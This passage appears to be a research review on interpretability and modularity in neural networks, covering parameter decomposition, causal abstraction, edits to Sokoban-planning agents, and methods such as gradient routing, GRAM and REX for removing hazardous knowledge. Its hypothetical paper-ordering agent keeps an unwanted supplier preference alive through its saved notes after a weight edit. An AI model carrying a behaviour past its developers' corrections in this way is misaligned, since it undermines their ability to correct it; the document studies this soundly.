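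In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each reading activity along one direction and writing along another. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token. Training penalises any change in the output when pieces rated unimportant are wholly or partly removed. The combinations to remove are chosen at random or by an adversary that looks for the most damaging ones.

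Pieces are tested in combination because they can cancel out. If one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues' rule counts both as important. The rule also excludes a decomposition that works as a lookup table, with one made-up piece for each training example, because it could reproduce every output only while all the other pieces were switched off.

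The decomposition produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. The model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) was 2.71 before the decomposition, 2.84 with random partial removals, and 2.94 with every piece of zero importance removed. The original model had reached a loss of about 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the pieces that were supposed to be unimportant did matter to some extent.

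The adversary could do much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far its removals shifted the model's predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. It reached 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps. They argue that complete robustness is too much to ask, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts of the model that do almost nothing. They don't know how much robustness is enough. For now, their pieces are approximately removable in ordinary combinations, but not in all of them.

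Most of the pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. For example, one pair of pieces made several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. Removing that pair's contribution from the calculation destroyed this attention in all the heads where it had been strong or moderate. Someone who treated each head as a module would have described the same function several times.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand, changing it from helping to complete emoticons to making the model predict "o" as the next character. For comparison, they trained a small add-on to the same weights to make the same change with as few side effects as possible. An add-on trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. An add-on trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. They had picked the emoticon example because the model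 seemed to have pieces that only completed emoticons, which should have made a selective edit easier, so there is little evidence yet that this kind of decomposition makes edits more selective than ordinary training does.

### Matching a network to a simpler causal model

Patching shows that a component matters, but not what it represents. Causal abstraction tests a specific claim about what the component represents. Researchers write down a simpler causal model and check whether changes inside the network have the effects the simpler model predicts.

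Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One simple model first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Another first computes T = b + c and then adds a. They always give the same answer, so ordinary inputs can't tell us which one the network resembles. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a base input, say 1, 2, 3, and a donor input, say 4, 5, 9.
2. In the simple model, replace S for the base input (3) with S for the donor (9). The answer changes from 6 to 12.
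3. In the network, find the activity that supposedly represents S, and replace it with the same activity from the donor run.
4. Check whether the network now answers 12.
5. Repeat with many inputs. The share of matching answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the network really computed T, and researchers swapped the activity for T, the answer would be 1 + 14 = 15.

In Asiaee's terms, the test needs two maps. The first translates the network's activity into the variables of the simple model, and the second translates a change to one of those variables into a change inside the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe a common way of learning them, called distributed alignment search. Like Saha and colleagues' method, it looks for new coordinates W in which each variable has its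 own block. If D selects the block for S, the patched activity is:

W⁻¹[(I − D)W h_base + D W h_donor]

Here h_base and h_donor are the network's activity on the two inputs, and I − D selects everything outside the block. Training adjusts W, but not the network, until the swaps produce the answers that the simple model predicts. Researchers then measure accuracy on new inputs.

Suppose one unit holds S + c and another holds c. Their activity is (6, 3) for the base input and (18, 9) for the donor. Copying only the first unit from the donor to the base would give an answer of 18. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives S, so in the coordinates (S, c) the base is (3, 3) and the donor is (9, 9). Copying only S gives (9, 3), which converts back to unit activity of (12, 3), and the answer is 12, as predicted.

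High accuracy is evidence that the network has a variable that plays the role of S, at least for the swaps tested. Asiaee stresses that the choice of swaps is part of the claim. If a simple model has ten variables and each has a 10% chance of being swapped, a typical test changes one. If each has a 50% chance, a typical test changes five. A network could pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

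The number of tests matters too. By Asiaee's simplest bound, measuring accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tests, but evaluators often run a few thousand. The bound assumes that they choose the number in advance and don't stop when the result looks good.

A match between a causal model and a network may also come from the map rather than from the network. Grant and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear map could match any simple causal model to a network. Linear maps like W are less flexible, which is one reason to prefer them.

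### Activity that the network never produces

Every test so far puts a network into a state it may never reach by itself. Grant and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activity of two units always stays within a circle of radius 1, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Copying the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. With enough swaps, some states will fall outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the units, in which any value of one unit can occur with any value of the other.

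They found the same problem in three widely used methods, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. Intervening with each method produced activity that was further from natural activity than two samples of natural activity were from each other.

Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, as they do when their weights cancel it out. It can be misleading if the unnatural activity triggers a pathway that is normally inactive. In the two-unit example, suppose a later unit turns on only when the sum of the two activities exceeds 1.5. Within the circle, the sum never exceeds 1.41, so this unit is always off. At (1, 1), the sum is 2 and the unit turns on. If the unit pushes the output in the direction the researchers predicted, they will take the result as confirmation of a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. The unnatural activity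 may also change the network's behaviour in ways that appear only on untested inputs.

Whether the difference is harmful depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway produces it. Grant and colleagues also tried penalizing unnatural activity when training the maps. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this kept the patched activity closer to its natural range without reducing accuracy. A version of the penalty also improved results on unfamiliar inputs in small artificial tasks. They present it as a first step.

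Ablation has the same weakness when zero is an unnatural value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons that affected how a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose between two capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were additive and carried over to new questions, so the result was convincing by the usual standards.

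But when Yavuz gave the same neurons their values from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. Their activity was typically about 2.5 in size and varied by only about 0.1 between questions. The model depended on these neurons staying near their usual values, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular country or city.

### Several answers for one network

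Even a well-run test can support more than one set of modules. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms could match the same network with an interchange accuracy of 100%, and one algorithm could match several subspaces equally well.

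Larger models can have alternatives too. Yavuz tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions that need two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model score the intermediate answer, here "France", higher than the correct one.

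He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The smallest subset that switched the model's preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the preference alone. This was more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. He didn't look for alternatives outside each group, so there may be more.

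If two sets of neurons can each produce an effect, both findings are correct, but neither set is *the* mechanism. It is more worrying if the circuit a search finds depends on the researcher's settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 versions of a search for the name-identification circuit in GPT-2 small. The versions differed in choices such as how to ablate components and how to score the result, and every option came from published software. About half (7,561) produced a circuit, and the typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

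That figure overstates the disagreement, because the circuits contained anywhere from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 can overlap with one of 10,000 by at most 0.1%. It is fairer to compare circuits of the same size by whether they place the behaviour mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Pairs of circuits differed on this 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore found some real structure, but two competent researchers could still easily reach conflicting conclusions about where in the model it was. The study covered only one task in one small model.

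Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't show which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. Similarly, a new intervention may distinguish two sets of modules that pass all the same tests.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure. They start with a list of candidate causal models, run an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, and drop those that predicted wrongly. They repeat this until no permitted intervention can separate the remaining models. If a correct model was on the list, all the remaining models correctly predict the result of every permitted intervention.

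Researchers tried this method on networks that classify images of digits in which ink colour tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on new images of this kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers disagreed with its shape 26% of the time. An average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to determine what a network was responding to. The guarantee failed when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate model relied on. In such cases, twenty extra randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

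## Do interventions on an agent with a body or a memory stay local?

An agent's actions change its surroundings and therefore what it perceives next. The agent may also store information for later use. An intervention can therefore also spread through the agent's surroundings and its memory. Both routes are easiest to trace in simulated agents with only a few neurons.

### Agents with a few neurons

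In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer analysed a simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. A genetic algorithm had evolved its nervous system by repeatedly varying the most successful agents of each generation. Beer and two colleagues also evolved agents for a task that needs memory. Each of two smells predicts either edible or inedible food, and the agent must open its mouth only for edible food. The pairing reverses without warning, so the agent must change its response when the food turns out to be bad.

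Evolution sets the constants in the agent's equations, so whatever the agent learns during its life has to be stored in the activity of its neurons. The simplest successful agents had three neurons. The researchers first kept a smell constantly present and mapped the attractors that the neural activity moved towards. They then let smells and food come and go as usual, and recorded the activity at the end of each signal. The recorded states fell into distinct clusters, and the agent moved through them in one of two cycles, depending on which smell currently predicted edible food.

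The two cycles can't be changed separately, because both depend on the same three neurons and the same constants. But someone could change which cycle the agent is in. Pushing the activity from one cycle into the other should make the agent open its mouth for the wrong smell until the taste of the food moves the activity back. An edit to this kind of memory would last only until the environment reversed it.

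Beer's group uses the term "quasistatic approximation" for this method of holding an input fixed to find the attractors and then letting it vary. They also applied it to an agent that watches one object fall and then has to catch or avoid a second object, depending on which is bigger. Early in the second object's fall, the agent's activity heads towards a single attractor whatever the objects' sizes. Later there are two attractors, one for catching and one for avoiding.

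A much simpler equation than the agent's own shows what this means for interventions:

x' = sx − x³

Let s be the sensory input, which rises from −1 to 1 as the object falls. Suppose the agent catches the object if x ends up positive and avoids it if x ends up negative. When s is −1, the only attractor is at 0, and a push of 0.1 away from it shrinks to 0.005 within 3 units of time. When s is 1, the attractors are at 1 and −1, and a push of 0.1 from 0 grows to 0.90 in the same time. The same small push therefore has little effect early in the fall, but later it determines whether the agent catches the object.

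We could instead describe the agent and the falling object as one system with a single fixed rule. This would give the same predictions but hide how the attractors change as the object falls. So the boundary between agent and environment depends partly on how we model them. Smooth equations also don't show that behaviour has no distinct stages, which is what van Gelder suggested about the Watt governor. The smell agents' equations are just as smooth, but an agent's state reflects which smell has recently led to edible food, while the governor's state at one moment shows only how far the engine is from equilibrium, not whether a lighter load or a hotter fire disturbed it.

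The researchers also measured how much information each neuron's activity carried about the sizes of the falling objects. One neuron carried the most information about their relative size when the paths towards catching and avoiding were furthest apart. This shows where the information was, but silencing the neuron would be a better test of whether the agent needed it.

According to Beer, in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, behaviour should be analysed at the level of the whole system of brain, body and environment. As in the wider debate over embodiment, this is a stronger point about how to explain a system than about whether its parts can be changed separately. A programmer can alter one neuron's rule in these agents without altering the others. But the agent then moves differently, the object appears in a different part of its view, and every neuron that depends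 on the senses receives different input. A map of the connections inside the agent would not include this route through the body and environment.

### Modules for movement

Evidence from real bodies is less complete, because nobody has the equations. In *From Modules to Movement*, Salatiello (2026) reviews research on the motor system and argues that modularity is one of its fundamental principles. Damage to different regions causes different problems. People with a damaged cerebellum often have trouble coordinating several joints and adjusting their movements when the results change. Damage to the primary motor cortex often causes weakness on the opposite side of the body and a loss of dexterity.

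Some of these effects appear far from the damage. In Parkinson's disease, the loss of dopamine-producing cells makes one pathway through the basal ganglia overactive. This pathway inhibits the thalamus too much, so the thalamus excites the motor cortex too little, and the patient has trouble starting to move. In Huntington's disease the same pathway is underactive, and the patient makes involuntary movements. Both diseases alter the same pathway in opposite directions, so their opposite symptoms are not a double dissociation. In both, the motor cortex could behave abnormally without any change in its own rule.

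Electrical stimulation gives more direct evidence, though the results depend on how long it lasts. Fritsch showed in 1870 that briefly stimulating particular places in the motor cortex makes particular groups of muscles twitch. Longer stimulation moves several joints, and Graziano and colleagues found in 2002 that these movements often end in a posture specific to the place stimulated, such as the hand at the mouth. The modules therefore seem to be groups of muscles when the intervention is brief and whole actions when it is longer.

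Salatiello acknowledges that undamaged regions may compensate for damaged ones. Later studies also found that the injuries in several classic cases, including HM's, were more extensive than doctors first thought, and that the symptoms depended on wider networks. Theories of motor control also disagree about what the modules are. One divides control into jobs such as estimating the body's state and choosing commands, another into reusable patterns of muscle activity, and a third into subspaces of neural activity. Salatiello points out that all three rely on modules, but this shared reliance is weak evidence for any particular set.

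### Reading and editing a plan

Artificial agents that play games allow much more precise tests. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups have studied networks that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move does. Both used the same design, a recurrent network whose three layers all run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board.

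Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first looked for plans in the network's activity. They trained linear classifiers, or probes, to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, if ever. The probes predicted far better from the network's activity than from the picture of the board alone. Together, their predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

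They then edited the plans. If g is the activity at one square in one layer, the edit is:

g' = g + w

Here g' is the edited activity, and w is the direction in activity that the probe associates with an answer such as "up" or "never". The test levels had a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. The edit added the direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move, such as "up", at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent took the long route and solved the level, so the test also checked whether the rest of its planning still worked.

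| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe's directions | Agent's path: random directions | Box's route: probe's directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is the success rate over 200 levels, averaged over five probes or five sets of random directions. The random directions' success rates varied a lot from set to set, so their averages are only a rough baseline. Even so, the probes' directions clearly did more than disturb the network.

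The effect spread beyond the edited squares, as intended. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the agent replanned to fit the edit, and four steps later its plan ran along the long route, including squares they had not edited.

But Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the network could not permanently restore the short route. When they left out that edit and edited only the start of the long route, the success rate fell, especially for the agent's own path. In some of those failures the agent may have returned to the short route, and in others it may have failed to solve the level. Edits that were too strong also failed more often, which Bush and colleagues attribute to activity unlike anything the network normally produces.

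Another test used 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of them if it had to move at once, but most of them if it first had a few steps to think. Bush and colleagues could replace some of this thinking time with an edit. One version marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would later walk through, which often led it to push the box out of the way. This worked well in layer 2 but much less well in layer 3. Marking a new direction for the box worked better in layer 3 than in layer 2, where it did no better than random edits. The same plan can be read from every layer, but the effect of an edit depends on which layer is changed.

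### Channels that store future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read a separately trained network's plans without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels", many of which mark the squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. The other 37 channels mostly hold short-term information, such as the next move or the positions of targets.

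To test this division, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the stored contents of all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing those of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing those of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter more as a memory, even when the same number of channels is erased. The test measured only one ability, so it doesn't show a double dissociation.

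They also tried to make the agent take a different action at a single step, in 10,000 situations:

| What they edited | How often the agent took the new action |
|---|---|
| Channels that broadcast the next move to every square | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
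| Probe's direction for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe's direction for agent movement | 20.7% |

The score for agent path channels is low partly because these channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The probes did worse than the channels, and Taufeeque and colleagues think this is because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Bush and colleagues had much more success using probes to change the agent's path, though not a box's route. But they studied a different network and tested it differently, making edits at many steps of specially built levels.

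The most reliable edits in the table should change the plan least. They override the channels for the next move, which get that move from the path channels, so a single override leaves the old plan in place. We expect the agent to return to that plan where it can, but in Sokoban it sometimes can't, because one push may have trapped a box in a corner. The edit would then have a permanent effect on the board even though the plan in the network's memory survived.

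### When the network undoes an edit

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network builds and revises its plans, and this helps predict which edits will last. The network extends paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, a few squares at a time. When a path runs into a wall, negative activity at the wall spreads back along the path and weakens it, so another path can replace it.

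They tested this by making the negative activity positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same change prevented the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, but in only 49% for channels that represent the next few moves. An edit that draws a path through an obstacle therefore has to overcome a process that normally removes such paths. Bush and colleagues' agent could also replan when new walls appeared in the middle of a level, which is useful but may also counteract edits.

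Two routes for the same box compete because, in the channels for the next few moves, activity for one direction suppresses activity for the others. A small advantage therefore soon becomes a clear choice. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the suppression between "down" and "right" by setting the relevant weights to zero, both routes stayed active. This edit changed a rule, whereas most of their other edits changed only the state.

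This competition can also make the effect of a single edit last. In one level with a path of 7 squares and another of 13, the researchers wrote both paths into the network's starting state, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. In each case, the researchers edited the state only once, and the winning path then suppressed the other, much as a small push in the catching task decides the outcome once there are two attractors.

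A stored copy may also have the opposite effect and undo an intervention. Sometimes the agent must push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel, while the earlier push suppresses "down" in the short-term channel. After the first push, the network copies "down" from the long-term channel to the short-term one. If someone erased "down" from the short-term channel alone, the same transfer would probably restore it. This is a prediction, because the transfer was traced in normal play and not after an erasure.

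Changing the rules more broadly had mixed results. The network had trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares, and its plans faded on larger ones. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2 let it solve one kind of zigzag level up to 25 × 25, up from 15 × 15. A factor of 1.4 was less reliable. On one 40 × 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop, and activity on other squares became chaotic. Those weights also control backtracking, so strengthening one function can damage the other.

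Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and competition in four more networks they had trained separately. They still can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes the whole plan.

### A language-model agent as a loop

In the Sokoban experiments, each test ended with the level or sooner. A persistent language-model agent may run for months, and it has more places to store things:

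| Part | What changes it | How long a change can last |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training or a direct edit | Until the next training or edit |
| Context | Every token the model reads or writes | Until the session ends or the text drops out |
| Stored memory | Notes that the agent or a user saves | Across sessions, until someone deletes them |
| Tools | Updates, settings and saved scripts | Until the next update |
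| Environment | The actions of the agent and everyone else | Sometimes indefinitely |

These parts form a loop. At the start of a session, software copies some of the stored notes into the context. The weights determine how the model responds to that context, and its responses call tools that act on the environment. The results enter the context, and the agent saves some of them as new notes.

A quasistatic approximation works here too. For a single reply, we can treat the weights and notes as fixed. Over a hundred sessions, the notes change, though the weights may not. Like the agents that learned about smells, this agent can learn without any change to its weights.

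### A preference that comes back from the notes

A hypothetical agent orders paper for an office and keeps notes between sessions. Its developers discover that it prefers a supplier called Harlow even when others are cheaper, so they edit the weights to remove this preference. They test the edited model with empty notes, and it chooses the cheapest supplier every time. But the deployed agent's notes still include "We order paper from Harlow". The agent reads this in its next session, orders from Harlow and saves a note about the order.

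If the developers instead erase the notes and leave the weights alone, the agent's weights lead it to order from Harlow, and it then records the order in a new note.

Suppose that either source is enough to produce the order, and that the agent always records what it did:

| Intervention | Preference in weights | Preference in notes | Next order from Harlow? | Preference in notes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
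| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Erase the notes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do both before the next session | No | No | No | No |

The developers can change the weights and the notes separately, but neither change alone affects the order. If they tested one part at a time, neither would seem to matter, as with the OR gate in activation patching.

The order of the two interventions also matters. If the developers edit the weights first, they can erase the notes at any later time, and the preference will be gone. If they erase the notes first and the agent runs even one session before they edit the weights, it will write the preference down again. This asymmetry exists because the weights affect the notes through the agent's behaviour, but the notes don't change the weights. It would disappear if the developers later trained the model on records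 of its own sessions, because the preference could then return from the notes to the weights.

Real notes would probably not determine the agent's choice completely. Suppose the notes list ten past orders, all from Harlow, and the edited agent picks one at random. Nine times out of ten it reuses that order's supplier, and otherwise it chooses a different one. Each session's new order then replaces a random entry in the list. On average, Harlow's share of the list falls by 1% per session, so it takes about 69 sessions to halve. A test of five sessions would show almost no improvement, even though the edit to the weights is permanent and the preference is slowly disappearing.

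Erasing all the notes would also remove delivery addresses and other things the agent needs. Deleting only the sentence about Harlow might leave an entry such as "repeat last month's order", which could preserve the behaviour. The environment can preserve it too. Harlow may have a standing order that nobody has cancelled, or may offer a discount for past purchases that would lead even an agent with no preference to choose it.

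To find out where such a preference is stored, developers could run four copies of the agent in the same simulated environment, one for each combination of original or edited weights with original or empty notes. They would need to run each copy for many sessions and compare whole sequences of orders, since any single order from Harlow could be reasonable. They could also swap in notes from an agent that had never preferred Harlow, because empty notes may themselves change how an agent behaves. If only the copies with the original notes kept ordering from Harlow, whatever their weights, the developers would know that the preference was stored in the notes rather than in the weights they had been editing.

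## Can separable modules be built or trained into a network?

The developers in the Harlow example had to find the source of a preference after the agent had acquired it. Researchers have also tried to decide in advance which part of a network will perform a function. Some penalise connections during training, some control which weights each example updates, and some divide the network into blocks. Robot programmers can go further and write the controller as a set of replaceable parts.

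### Charging for long connections

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave every neuron in a small network a position on a plane. During training they charged the network for each weight w in proportion to

log(d|w| + 1)

where d is the distance between the two neurons it joins, less a constant. A weight of size 1 costs 0.69 when d is 1 and 1.39 when d is 3. The logarithm also makes one strong connection cheaper than two weak ones. At d = 1, a single weight of 2 costs 1.10, but two weights of 1 cost 1.39. From time to time the training program swapped the positions of neurons if this lowered the total charge, so neurons with strong links ended up close together.

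The networks controlled agents in three grid games. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. The second was the same game in three dimensions. In the third, the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys. As the penalty rose, the networks split into modules that each handled movement along one axis. In the obstacle games, these modules eventually had no connections between them. In the key game, both modules kept using the input that identified the correct key, because neither could choose a direction without it.

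To detect the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues grouped neurons by their weights, then merged groups to improve two scores. The scores measured the share of a group's connection strength that stayed inside it and how well the grouping matched one based on correlated activity. Neither score measures what a module does, so they set all of a module's parameters to −50, which effectively disabled it, and watched the agent play 10,000 games. Disabling a module cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network and up and down moves by 95% in another. In a network with a lower charge, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%.

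In the obstacle games, an agent with a disabled module succeeded less often, but its actions were no more likely to end in failure. The remaining modules apparently still worked, which is good evidence that disabling one had a selective effect. But the task made modules easier to separate, because movement on a grid divides naturally into axes. When Soligo and colleagues trained a network on the video game Pong, they got a single module.

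At the lowest penalty that produced modules, average success fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle games and by 0.8% in the key game. Training took 17% longer, but the finished networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters. At higher penalties, the networks in the obstacle games relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, so some of the extra separation may have come from ignoring information the agent needed.

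Golechha and colleagues (2025) used a different penalty, which encourages weights to form clusters that don't interact. According to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), this produced smaller circuits, but Golechha and colleagues reported that the clusters did not become more specialised in particular tasks. Smaller circuits may be easier to study, but if a cluster takes part in every task, removing it would not disable just one of them.

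### Choosing which weights learn from which examples

A network learns by working out how a small change in each weight would alter its error, and then moving each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The first of these quantities is the gradient. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control where this learning happens, by multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form:

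change in weight = −(learning rate) × (mask for this example) × (gradient)

A mask of 1 lets the weight learn from the example, and a mask of 0 prevents it.

Suppose a model's output is a + b, where a is a weight in the part we want to keep and b is a weight in the part we plan to remove. Both start at 0, and the right answer on hazardous examples is 1. Ordinary training raises both weights equally until each is 0.5, so removing b leaves half the ability. If the mask stops a from learning, b rises to 1, and removing b removes all of the ability.

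If only half of the hazardous examples have labels and both weights learn from the rest, b learns from twice as many examples as a. It ends up at 2/3 and a at 1/3, so removing b leaves a third of the ability. Data filtering would discard the labelled examples, but the model would still learn the whole ability from the unlabelled ones.

Cloud and colleagues call this advantage "absorption". Because b already supplies part of the answer, the error on unlabelled examples is smaller and a has less to learn. To test this, they trained a small model on children's stories, routed what it learned from forest stories to extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. When some forest stories had no label, this removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at other stories, increasingly so as they routed more data. When every forest story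 had a label, filtering was the most robust method.

The results were less clean in a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Removing those neurons raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the removal was not selective by itself. The effect became selective only after they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two virology examples, which left the error 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

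Cloud and colleagues also applied gradient routing to an agent that could walk to a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or a ghost, which they didn't. The agent had one block of neurons for each. When the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, they let only the matching block learn from the episode. Afterwards they used the diamond block alone. With 5% of squares visible, this agent did about as well as conventionally trained agents with six times as many visible squares. The researchers point out that the method requires an agent to behave coherently after losing a block, which will not always happen.

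### What remains after removal

Cloud and colleagues had blocked the learning signal at the outputs of certain neurons. This also weakens the signal for earlier weights that should learn from the example, and the weights that carry those outputs onwards can still learn from it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead compute every gradient normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero. When they are confident that an example is harmless, they switch off the removable weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

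To measure how much knowledge leaked into the protected weights, they trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and then removed its Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these are all very small models.

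They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 92 million tokens of retraining to reach normal performance on biology, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. After RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activity on unwanted text, 13 million tokens were enough. Their method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same performance on other subjects.

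Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several abilities at once with a method called GRAM. They gave every MLP block a small module for each restricted subject. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without it. After a single training run, a developer can switch modules on or off for different users, instead of doing a separate run for each set of abilities.

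In a test on 48 categories of children's stories, removing a module left the model about as good at one category as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. This was close to the result of filtering the category out of the training data, which gave a model that reached 65%. Both figures are high because most of what helps to predict a story is general knowledge of language. On general stories, the model with modules matched an ordinary model 94% of the way through training, compared with 96% for filtering.

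In a larger test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters and gave them modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results closely matched those of filtering, but so did those of a simpler method, which trains a model on filtered text, freezes it and then adds small modules. GRAM did better than the simpler method when several modules were on together, and when half the training data had no labels. In the unlabelled case, GRAM's score on removed subjects was 0.60 of an ordinary training run's, while filtering and the simpler method both scored 0.85 (lower is better).

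GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, although Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They measured prediction error, not success at dangerous tasks, and their retraining attack used only about half a million tokens per subject. They don't know how later training, such as training to follow instructions, would affect the separation. Anthropic, an AI developer whose researchers took part in the work, describes the results as preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in any production model.

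### Moving knowledge inside a trained model

Developers have to set up these methods before a model learns the hazardous material. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge that a model already had. They used mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, works as follows:

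1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most beyond their use by ordinary text. Add copies of them and weaken the originals.
2. Train on hazardous text, updating only the copies among the experts, and on ordinary text with the copies switched off. Also train the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
3. Delete the copies.
4. Apply a light version of RMU to what is left.

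They measured biological knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. One version of the model Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% with the copies and 32.4% without them. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped less, from 80.1% to 77.2%.

But both of these versions had already been through the clean-up in step 4. For another model, Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues give the WMDP-Bio score before and after each change:

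| | Copies present | Copies deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clean-up | 79.4% | 64.3% |
| After the clean-up | 61.9% | 29.6% |

Deleting the copies alone lowers the score by 15.1 points, and the clean-up alone lowers it by 17.5. Doing both lowers it by 49.8 points, far more than the sum. This resembles the OR gate in activation patching. REX seems to have duplicated much of the knowledge rather than moved it, so the model could still answer many questions while that knowledge remained in either place.

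Side effects varied between models. When Jin and colleagues deleted the copies to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4, its scores on the cybersecurity test and a mathematics test both fell by 9.5 points. After further training, the same deletion lowered the cybersecurity score by 11.1 points and the mathematics score by only 2.2. When they removed biology knowledge, more than half of the loss on MMLU came from ten biology and health subjects that make up 15% of the questions.

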